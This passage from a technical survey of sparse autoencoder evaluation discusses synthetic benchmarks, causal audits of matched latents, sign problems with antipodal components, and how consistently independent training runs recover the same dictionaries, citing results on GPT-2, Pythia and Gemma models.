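Training settings probably also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary in their Matryoshka autoencoders its own loss for reviving dead latents, which improved the results, especially at low L0. They also tuned JumpReLU's starting threshold for artificial data and adjusted its penalty automatically during training to reach the intended L0. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own test.

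The two rankings contradict each other less than they seem to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's table doesn't show that Matryoshka beats TopK, because it leaves out plain TopK, which won every comparison Korznikov and colleagues ran. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of their simplified data, because they found no sign of it on real activations.

The choice of L0 can change a result as much as the choice of architecture. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes TopK autoencoders trained on a toy network that represents 22 components in eight dimensions. They recovered all 22 in every run with four active latents but only 11% with 13, even though the reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller with 13. Korznikov and colleagues saw the opposite effect on SynthSAEBench, where all their dictionaries improved when they raised the number of active latents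 from 20 to 100, well past the true average of 34. A comparison at a single L0 is therefore weak evidence about an architecture, and a fair comparison uses the L0 at which each architecture does best.

### Is a narrow dictionary a fair test?

One objection to SynthSAEBench is that 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 components, so a method may fall short of a perfect score only because it has too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than there are true components, and that the mixing this causes is the problem they want people to solve.

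The reply holds for the scores, since the perfect oracle gets 1.0 on both MCC and F1 with the same 4,096 latents, which shows that a clean narrow dictionary is possible.

It is less clear that training could ever find one. The oracle ignores the rarer 12,288 components, which supply about nine of the 34 active on an average input. By that count, it would explain roughly three quarters of the variance. The trained autoencoders explain 77–84%, apparently because their latents cover part of what the oracle leaves out. If so, optimising the same objective more thoroughly won't lead to the true components. The low scores would then reflect the use of reconstruction as an objective for narrow dictionaries, and wouldn't show how well the same architectures would do with enough latents.

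Nobody knows how many components a language model has, so treating the narrow case as the realistic one is also an assumption. Training at both widths makes sense. If recovery is poor at 4,096 latents and good at 16,384, hedging is the likely cause. If it is poor at both, something else is wrong too.

Other tests suggest that extra width helps but isn't sufficient. Conjecture's autoencoders succeeded with up to eight latents per component, and TopK did well on the Linear Representation Bench with 16. But three architectures with exactly the right width failed in Korznikov and colleagues' test, and only TopK scored above 0.5 in their wide dictionaries on SynthSAEBench.

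### What artificial data leave out

The other main objection is that real activations contain things nobody has thought to put in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this. Their components are all one-dimensional directions, so curved manifolds are missing. The directions overlap only at random, so related concepts are no closer together than unrelated ones. They also admit that they don't know how to set the number of components, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, because nobody has measured these in a real model.

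SynthSAEBench has no equivalent of the few enormous activations found in some language models, and this omission turned out to matter a great deal. Its only constant part has a length of 0.5, compared with 28 for the whole activation. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the affected language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, and found that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. A dictionary can then explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving a third of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The dominant direction can also be written as a sparse sum in more than one way, so each training run builds it from different latents.

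Delisle and Tan deal with the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. An artificial test could reproduce the problem by adding one huge component to the data and checking whether a method still finds the others.

The amount of overlap is another guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose theirs to match the overlap of a billion components in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, measured by the cosine between nearest neighbours. But this cosine doesn't measure how many components are active at once, which matters more for recovery. With 34 active out of a billion, recovery needs about 1,170 of the model's 2,304 dimensions by the rule of thumb, so the difficulty would be similar to the benchmark's. With 200 active, the L0 that Section 5 reported as reasonable for this model, it needs about 6,170. If a real model had that many active, the benchmark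 would be far too easy.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their data by noting that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real language models. Matryoshka has good latents but reconstructs poorly, Matching Pursuit reconstructs well but has poor latents, BatchTopK and JumpReLU are nearly equal, supervised probes beat all the autoencoders, and a higher L0 raises recall but lowers precision. They knew these patterns beforehand, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting them would have been. It is still some evidence, because a simple generator with no language in it could easily have produced a different ranking.

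The ranking also held under most changes to the design. Matryoshka stayed ahead on latent quality, and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength and rank of the correlations, lowered the firing rates, or replaced the trees with deeper ones that branch less. But when they made the strengths vary much more, the plain L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, and they can't explain why. Nobody knows how much strengths vary in a language model, so the ranking may not hold there.

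Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, and Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that data more realistic than those in their own test would only make recovery harder. Both arguments depend on artificial data being easier than real activations in every way that matters. Artificial data are surely easier in being linear, but the arrangement of their directions may not be easier, because a trained network may keep apart the directions of components that often occur together, which a random generator doesn't do. And 20 active components in 100 dimensions may well be more crowded than anything in a real model. A failure on artificial data is strong evidence against a method only if the test leaves enough room for the right answer and the method had suitable training settings.

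## Check that a matched component fires and acts

An atom can match a component's direction exactly while its latent fails to fire when the component is present, as the "dog" latent failed on dachshunds in Section 5. An assessor therefore has to run the encoder on inputs that contain the component to check that the latent fires, then change the latent and measure how the network's behavior changes.

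### An audit with exact answers

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal did this for a toy network. The network compresses the strengths z of 32 components into an eight-dimensional activation x, then tries to rebuild them as y:

x = Wz

y = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each component is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Errors on the first component have the most weight in the training loss, and the weight falls by 10% from each component to the next. The trained network drops the ten components with the lowest weights and represents the other 22 well, so an autoencoder should find them.

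Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the activations and audited two of them, one with four active latents per input and one with 13. Only about one of the 22 components is active on an average input, so 13 is far too many. Each component's match was the atom with the highest absolute cosine, and the component counted as recovered if that cosine was at least 0.90. Every match then went through two tests:

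- **Ablation:** present the component alone, set the matched latent to zero, and measure how far the network's output for that component falls.
- **Steering:** take inputs without the component, force the latent to a fixed value, and measure how far the output rises.

Specificity is the change in the target divided by the average change in the other outputs. A value near 1 means the intervention changed the target about as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

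With four active latents, the median ablation specificity was 169. With 13 it was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 samples of their component. The audit's best-known figure, that up to 77% of recovered components are causally inert, is this 17 out of 22, but the 22 include every nearest match, and most of those were poor. Only about two of the 22 components passed the 0.90 cosine threshold, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 silent latents as having passed it, with a cosine of 0.92. The other silent latents point in the wrong direction, so there is no particular reason to expect them to fire.

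Bal later retrained both autoencoders with settings that make a run exactly repeatable:

| Run | Active latents | Components that pass the 0.90 bar | Of these, latent never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Original | 13 | about 2 of 22 | 1 |
| Repeatable | 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Repeatable | 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The 9% figure for the well-trained autoencoder holds in both runs, but the figure for the degraded one drops from 77% to 17% in the repeatable run. That autoencoder is also hardly degraded any more, since it recovers 82% of the directions instead of 11%. Bal explains that the new settings led training to different weights, but this seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 11% had varied by only about six percentage points across three random seeds. The silent latents in the repeatable run had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998, so the audit does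 show that a latent can be silent despite a nearly perfect match. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens.

### Two components on one axis

All five silent matches in the repeatable run came from antipodal pairs, which are pairs of components with opposite directions.

In a two-dimensional example, components 1 and 2 have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (−1, 0), and the dictionary has a single atom for this axis, a = (1, 0). Its encoder applies a ReLU to the first coordinate of the activation. When component 1 has strength 3, the activation is (3, 0) and the latent is 3. When component 2 has strength 3, the activation is (−3, 0) and the ReLU sets the latent to 0.

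| Test | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cosine with the atom | 1 | 1 |
| Signed cosine with the atom | 1 | −1 |
| Latent when the component has strength 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fall in output when the latent is set to zero | 3 | 0 |
| Rise in output from steering | 3 (latent forced to 3) | 3 (latent forced to −3) |

In the audited autoencoder with four active latents, one latent fired on every sample of one component, with an ablation specificity of 535, and never fired for that component's opposite. A score that ignores signs counts both components as recovered, even though the latent detects only one of them.

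Bal concludes that better training can't remove this problem, because a better autoencoder just learns the shared axis more precisely. That follows only if the dictionary has one atom per axis. With 128 latents for 22 components, the dictionary has room for a second atom pointing the other way, and the reconstruction error suggests that other latents cover the missing side. Leaving out a component present on 5% of inputs would add about 0.017 to the average squared error if its direction has length near 1, but the total error of the original autoencoders with four active latents was only about 0.011. If the dictionary contains this second atom, with a cosine of 0.999, unsigned matching will still select a silent atom at −0.9997 instead.

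Signed cosines avoid this mistake. For autoencoders with non-negative codes, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately selects the latents with the best positive and best negative alignment, which also shows whether the dictionary has an atom for each sign.

Autoencoders for real models often have both. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined latents that fire unusually often in autoencoders for Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights. The directions alone don't show whether such a pair represents one component that takes both signs, such as the male–female axis that *AbsTopK* (2025) gives as an example, or two components that lie on the same line, as in the toy network.

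### Competition for a place

The audit's other proposed cause is competition between latents. Under TopK, a latent with a strong input still stays off if k others have stronger ones. Suppose k is 2 and a component gives three latents inputs of 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. If the third latent has the matching atom, it stays off whenever the component appears alone at this strength.

This can happen, but there is little evidence that it did. Bal blames competition for most of the 17 silent latents in the original run, but poor matches would explain their silence equally well. The repeatable run has one candidate, with a cosine of 0.924. It counts as a silent match on a Windows computer but not on a Linux one, because tiny rounding differences change the result.

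### Reading and writing

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a latent as reading from the activation through its encoder weights and writing to it through its decoder weights. A latent is read-inert for a component if it never fires when the component is present, and write-inert if pushing the activation along the latent's atom doesn't change the component.

All five antipodal cases were read-inert but not write-inert. Ablating the latent had exactly zero effect, but steering with its atom gave specificities from 143 to 310, compared with medians of 38 and 17 for the two autoencoders. A monitor relying on such a latent would miss the component every time, although someone could still use the atom to induce the component.

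The steering result is weaker evidence about the latent than it might seem. In the worked example, steering component 2 meant forcing the latent to −3, a value its ReLU can never produce. This is the same as subtracting 3a from the activation, which would work even if the autoencoder had no encoder. The result shows that the network responds to the direction, but not that the latent represents the component.

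### A small check on GPT-2

Bal also audited a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts from astronomy to beekeeping. Each concept had eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Bal took the difference between the average activations on the two sets as the "true" direction. Because this estimate is rough, the threshold for a match was only 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched latents was silent.

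One in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 58%. The interventions were far less specific than in the toy network, with medians of 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering. The 76 concepts that failed may have no good atom, or eight prompts may be too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Bal notes that the firing and intervention tests don't depend on the estimated direction, but the estimated direction determines which latent gets tested.

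One atom was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The atom may have many meanings, or the shared match may be an artifact of the prompts. If prompts that contain a concept differ from those that don't in style as well as topic, every estimated direction will include the difference in style. Consistent with this, shared matches became more common when many of the prompts followed a single template.

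### Four known concepts in a language model

A researcher can also write sentences with known concepts and test several at once. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. They trained autoencoders on the activations these sentences produce in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

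An extended version of the DCI scores from Section 6 showed high disentanglement and informativeness but low completeness, so most latents seemed to respond to one concept while each concept involved many latents. A simple classifier generally needed about ten latents before its performance levelled off. The high disentanglement score is less impressive than it sounds because a wide dictionary can inflate it.

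These scores suggest that steering a latent might fail to move its concept but should leave the other concepts alone. Mueller and colleagues tested this by taking, for each value of a concept, such as "past" or "science", the latent that correlated with it most. They set the latent to five times its maximum and used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is the size of the target's change divided by the sum of the changes for all values of the other three concepts. The averages were low when science and positive sentiment were almost uncorrelated in the training data:

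| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift (trained on differences between sentences) | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The four concepts have 11 values, so each sum covers seven to nine unrelated values. A selectivity of 0.29 means that unrelated values moved, on average, roughly 40–50% as much as the target, while 0.84 means they moved about 15% as much. A latent that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14.

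### Why steering one concept moves others

When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents together, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between latents don't explain the spillover. Effects can add up perfectly even when neither latent is selective. Suppose one latent raises the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "positive" by 1, and another raises them by 0.5 and 3. If their effects add, steering both raises the log-odds by 2.5 and 4.

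A simple approximation shows what selectivity would require. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, treats the later layers as roughly linear for small changes. Adding α times an atom d to the activation then changes any later quantity q by about

Δq ≈ α(∇q · d)

where ∇q is the gradient of q with respect to the activation. To leave sentiment alone, a "science" atom would have to be perpendicular to the gradient of every sentiment value. Nothing in the autoencoder's loss encourages this, because the loss covers only reconstruction and sparsity at one layer.

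Another possible explanation is that the researchers steered the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that latents which detect a concept in the input rarely promote it in the output. Discarding latents with little effect on the expected words made steering two to three times as successful. But when Mueller and colleagues chose latents by their estimated effect on the final-layer classifier, steering had larger effects and was slightly less selective. Choosing latents that act on the target therefore doesn't stop them from acting on other things.

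The network itself may also connect the concepts. If a language model has learned that scientific writing is rarely emotional, even a perfect "science" component should change the sentiment of its output, so spillover doesn't prove that a latent is wrong. A useful control is to steer along a direction learned from labels for the same concept. If that causes just as much spillover, the autoencoder is probably not the cause.

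Some components should affect the output differently in different prompts. A component that helps copy a word, for example, should promote whichever word the prompt supplies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations across many prompts and rarely found that a latent had one consistent effect on the output. The effects of latents associated with a city's country were more often confined to a few directions, while the effects of latents associated with copying from the prompt were mostly scattered. An assessor has to predict the effect for each prompt, or a correct copying component will fail the test.

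### Three results for every component

Direction, firing and effect need separate tests:

1. **Direction.** Find the atom with the highest signed cosine, and note any atom with a cosine near −1.
2. **Firing.** Run the encoder on inputs with and without the component, and record how often the latent fires on each. Include inputs where other components are active, which the toy audit left out.
3. **Effect.** Set the latent to zero where the component is present, and raise it within its normal range where the component is absent. Compare the outcome with the intact reconstruction, as Hoang and colleagues do, so that reconstruction error doesn't count as an effect of the latent.

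The claim being assessed determines which result matters most. A monitor needs a latent that fires reliably, while a steering tool needs an atom that changes its target and little else. The results apply only to the trained autoencoder that was tested, so the assessor has to repeat the tests after retraining.

Each share should be calculated out of all the true components. In the repeatable run with 13 active latents, 15 of the 18 matched latents fired (83%), but only 68% of all 22 components had both a matching atom and a latent that fired. Components that fail the direction test should still go through the other two tests, using whichever latent detects them best, because a latent whose atom has a cosine of only 0.85 may still fire reliably and have the right effect.

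## Compare independent training runs

Most of the tests in the last three sections rely on known components. When the components are unknown, an assessor can still train a second autoencoder on the same activations from a different random starting point and check whether it learns the same dictionary. Researchers call this agreement "stability" or "consistency".

### What agreement implies about recovery

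Two runs that are both close to the truth must be close to each other (Section 2), so disagreement between runs limits how accurate both can be. If two matched atoms are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), at least one of them is 30 degrees or more from the true direction, so its cosine with that direction is at most 0.87.

Agreement between runs is necessary for recovery only if the claim covers the whole dictionary. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 components. The best 80 latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true components, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because that comparison also included the 80 surplus latents.

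Independent runs can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. In the hedging example from Section 5, a one-latent autoencoder has the lowest error when its atom is 32 degrees from the true direction. Every well-trained run will find that atom, so the runs agree perfectly, but each atom has a cosine of only 0.85 with the true direction.

The hedging example contradicts Song and colleagues' description of agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. Agreement and recovery do tend to rise together on artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods in 16 artificial settings and found a correlation between the two of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But the components in those settings fired independently, so no hierarchy or correlation among them could lead every run to the same wrong answer.

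Runs can also agree because they started in the same place. Archetypal autoencoders, a proposed remedy for instability, build each atom as a weighted average of typical activations, which a clustering algorithm selects. In the original experiments, the algorithm gave every run the same starting dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested the method on the language model Pythia-160M. With a shared start, the distance between two runs (one minus the average cosine similarity between each atom and the nearest atom in the other run) was zero before training and remained zero. With random starts, it was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. Agreement is evidence of convergence only if the runs start apart and move together, which a plot of the distance throughout training would show.

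Published dictionaries can have the same problem. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection. Similarities between those dictionaries may be partly due to the shared seed.

### How to run the comparison

1. Train at least three autoencoders on the same data, with new random starting values for both the encoder and the decoder. Changing the order of the data as well gives a stricter test.
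2. Match the atoms of each pair of runs one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm and signed cosines.
3. Report the average matched cosine and the shared fraction, which is the share of atoms whose match has a cosine of at least some threshold, usually 0.7.
4. Keep the same matching, run both encoders on new inputs, and report the code overlap: the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. If each run activates 40 latents and 20 of them match, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.
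5. Count the dead latents and the near-duplicate atoms in each dictionary.
6. Repeat the matching with a random dictionary, and recompute the code overlap after shuffling one run's inputs.

With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, a random dictionary has a matched cosine of only about 0.15, so chance explains little of a score of 0.8. An offset common to the atoms can explain more. For example, the atoms (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but they are perpendicular after we subtract the shared offset (3, 0, 0). Brzozowski and Chung found that the cluster centres used for archetypal atoms on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.36, which fell to about zero when they subtracted the mean activation.

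Duplicate atoms can inflate the agreement score because copies of an easily learned atom are easy to match. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 atoms on the vision model CLIP, with and without a penalty on similar atoms. Without the penalty, the average matched cosine was 0.85, but 5,564 atoms were duplicates. The penalty produced a more useful dictionary with only one duplicate, although its average matched cosine was lower, at 0.78.

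### Why one study reports 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. On one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, two runs shared only 30% of their latents. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, they shared 42%. Comparing more runs helped only a little, because about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of eight others. Some unmatched latents still had good explanations. One was automatically described as firing on definite articles and similar words in legal language. That description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, but the latent's match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

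Song and colleagues argue that agreement between runs should be a standard requirement. Without it, other researchers can't replicate a finding about a particular latent and must label every new dictionary from scratch. They also show that agreement can be much higher, with a score of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M.

The two studies measured different things, even on the same model:

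| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result on Pythia-160M | 42% | 0.80 |
| What the number means | Share of latents with the same match by encoder and by decoder, both with a cosine of at least 0.7 | Average absolute cosine of matched atoms |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Activations | Output of a feedforward layer | Residual stream (the running total that passes between layers) |
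| Training data | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Settings | A standard configuration, then varied | The configuration with the highest agreement |

The same average cosine can come from very different fractions of shared atoms, so an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% are shared. The average would be 0.80 if 70% of the atoms matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.33. With the same average, all of the atoms would pass a threshold of 0.7 if each had a cosine of 0.80, but only a third would pass if that third matched perfectly and the rest were just below 0.7. Song and colleagues report that 83% of the pairs have a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% can be above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's extra condition on the encoder could lower that share further.

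Song and colleagues' narrower dictionaries and choice of settings also favour a higher score. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries agree less. Song and colleagues chose the settings with the highest agreement, so their score shows what is achievable, not what a typical published dictionary would score. Their shorter training, however, should have lowered the score, because agreement rose with longer training in both studies. Agreement also depends on how often a latent fires. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common, so a high overall score gives little assurance about rare concepts.

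The studies also disagree about which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than L1 autoencoders, and Song and colleagues found the opposite. Many of the L1 latents in Song and colleagues' study rarely fired, which lowered the average. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger comparison, supports Paulo and Belrose. It used autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and counted an atom as unstable if at most 5% of other runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 10% of TopK atoms were unstable, compared with 0.3% of L1 atoms at similar sparsity. However, the L1 dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

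Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect TopK runs to agree. They argue that training pushes the encoder to return exactly the code that produced each activation, which would make sparse codes unique. But a standard encoder can't do this for every sparse code when there are more latents than dimensions (Section 5), so training can only approximate the ideal they describe.

### The same dictionary with different codes

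Even identical dictionaries can give different codes for the same activation. Suppose two runs both learn the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and k = 2. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, but it is also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. One run's encoder may use the first pair and the other's may use the second, so that their codes share no atoms.

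Nelson and colleagues prove their impossibility result with a larger version of this dictionary, in which all the atoms lie in a space of only k dimensions. A trained dictionary is unlikely to be that crowded, so they also looked for a way to measure how close real dictionaries come to this extreme.

The RIP would rule out the problem, but it covers too many sets of atoms to check. Nelson and colleagues restrict it to sets that occur in practice. For each pair of inputs, S is the set of latents active on at least one of them. The approximate RIP requires the squared length of Dz to be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z, for every such S and every code z that uses only latents in S.

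To estimate how well this holds, let G be the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S. The condition is equivalent to all the eigenvalues λᵢ of G lying between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Their average squared distance from 1 is

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)² = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where |S| is the number of atoms in S. Nobody has to compute the eigenvalues, because if n is a list of random normal numbers, the average of ‖Gn‖²/|S| is R(S) + 1. Nelson and colleagues also avoid going through pairs of inputs. For each input they take the 2k latents to which the encoder responds most strongly, on the assumption that these are the most likely to overlap.

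For two atoms with a cosine of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5, so R is 0.25 and δ is 0.5. R is an average, so in a larger set it can be low even when δ, which depends on the worst case, is high. If 80 atoms are all perpendicular except one pair with a cosine of 0.9, R is only 0.02 but δ is 0.9. A low R is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish the condition.

### When both must agree

Nelson and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign:

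- The approximate RIP holds in both runs with δ below 1.
- For every latent, there are two inputs on which it is the only active latent in common, and no two latents always fire together.
- Within each combination of k active latents, the strengths vary in all k directions.
- The strengths are the best least-squares fit for the latents that are active.
- The inputs are bounded, and the reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, with ε below a threshold.

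The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's argument in Section 3. When the error is low, the space spanned by each combination of latents in one run must lie close to the space spanned by some combination in the other. Two combinations that share a single latent in one run must then correspond to two that share a single latent in the other, so the shared latents can be matched across runs.

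After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak. It guaranteed enough varied inputs for each combination in one run, but the proof also requires those inputs to share a combination in the other run. The condition in the list fixes this by requiring the strengths to fill a region with positive volume.

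The limit on ε is very strict:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

Here ζ measures how varied the strengths are, and α falls from 1 to 0 as δ rises from 0 to 1. For k = 40 and inputs scaled to length 1, as in Nelson and colleagues' experiments, the right side can't exceed about 0.007. Their lowest mean squared error on Pythia-160M was 0.148, which means an error length of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit. The theorem explains what makes runs agree, but it doesn't apply to any of the autoencoders they trained on real models.

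It also can't rule out a shared bias, because its conditions apply to the learned codes, not the true components. If "dachshund" never occurs without "dog", the true dictionary violates the second condition, but the absorbed dictionary from Section 5 can meet it because its "dog" latent switches off for dachshunds. Two runs could then satisfy every condition while both learning the absorbed dictionary instead of the true one.

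### Better agreement on artificial data than on real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to TopK, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k largest entries in absolute value, so a latent can be negative. Their identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) adds a penalty on R. The multistep version (iSAE-ME) also replaces the encoder with one that revises its code five times. The artificial data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and both experiments used 4,096 latents with 40 active. The last column shows the overlap when a search algorithm chooses the codes instead of the trained encoder.

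| Data | Model | Squared error | R | Dictionary cosine | Code overlap | Code overlap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Artificial | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Artificial | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
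| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the artificial data, the multistep autoencoder is almost perfectly stable, with a code overlap of 0.997 compared with 0.113 for TopK. But the data put TopK at a disadvantage, because the components' strengths took both signs and TopK latents can't be negative. Allowing negative latents raises the dictionary cosine to 0.935. The remaining gap is mostly due to the encoder, since a search using the same dictionary gets an overlap of 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the ordinary encoder. The penalty on R makes almost no difference here, because R is already about 0.10, the value for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions.

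The advantage disappears on Pythia-160M. The multistep version has the lowest reconstruction error but a code overlap of 0.375, slightly below TopK's 0.398. At an overlap of 0.4, only about 23 of the 40 latents active in each run match, even though the dictionaries have an average cosine above 0.8. On DINOv2, a vision model, the multistep version scores 0.356, far below TopK's 0.519. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the more expressive encoder is harder to optimise, but 4,096 latents may also be too few for real activations.

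AbsTopK has the highest code overlap on Pythia-160M, 0.631 with the trained encoder, but the overlap is only 0.398 when the codes are found by search. If the dictionaries determined the codes, search should give at least as much overlap as the encoder. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the encoders, since two simple encoders with similar weights tend to choose the same latents, whether or not those latents are the only good choice. The penalty on R raises the overlap with search to 0.472, as we would expect from the theory, but lowers it for the trained encoder.

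### The same plane with different atoms

As Section 2 noted, runs can also disagree about individual atoms while agreeing about the space the atoms span. Suppose part of the activation lies in a plane. Run A learns three atoms at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

| Activation | Code in run A | Code in run B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
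| (1.5, 2.6) | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, with non-negative codes and at most two active latents. Yet each atom is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so the matched cosine is 0.5 and the shared fraction is zero. Absolute cosines would wrongly give a perfect match, because every atom in run A has an exact opposite in run B. The comparison alone can't show how the model uses the plane. If the model stores an angle there, both runs have recovered the plane and neither set of atoms is special. If it uses three separate components at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, only run A has recovered them.

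Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial test of this kind, with 80 components in general directions and 20 confined to one plane of a 32-dimensional space. Different runs found the 80 almost perfectly. Each of the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. The spark condition would suggest this result, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

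They then looked for the same pattern in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable latents fired less often and contributed less to reconstruction, even after adjusting for how often they fired. They also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

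To compare subspaces, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions among the unstable atoms of one run and measured how well those directions could reproduce the unstable atoms of another run. Those directions did nearly as well as the second run's own main directions. But the unstable atoms effectively spanned 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones, so their subspace is "low-rank" only relative to that of the stable atoms. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of an atom's squared length. The artificial test shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that it usually does.

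When the training was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, most of the stable atoms disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned, but it doesn't show that the atoms are the network's components.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Atoms can match without having the same effect on the network, because their latents may fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, separately removed that of its match in another run, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

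| Setting | Pairs that pass | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 89% |

A pair is a close match if its encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7. Only close matches passed, and at layer 6 about four in ten of them failed, so a high cosine was necessary in these settings but not sufficient. No pair passed after Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second autoencoder with one whose atoms stayed random.

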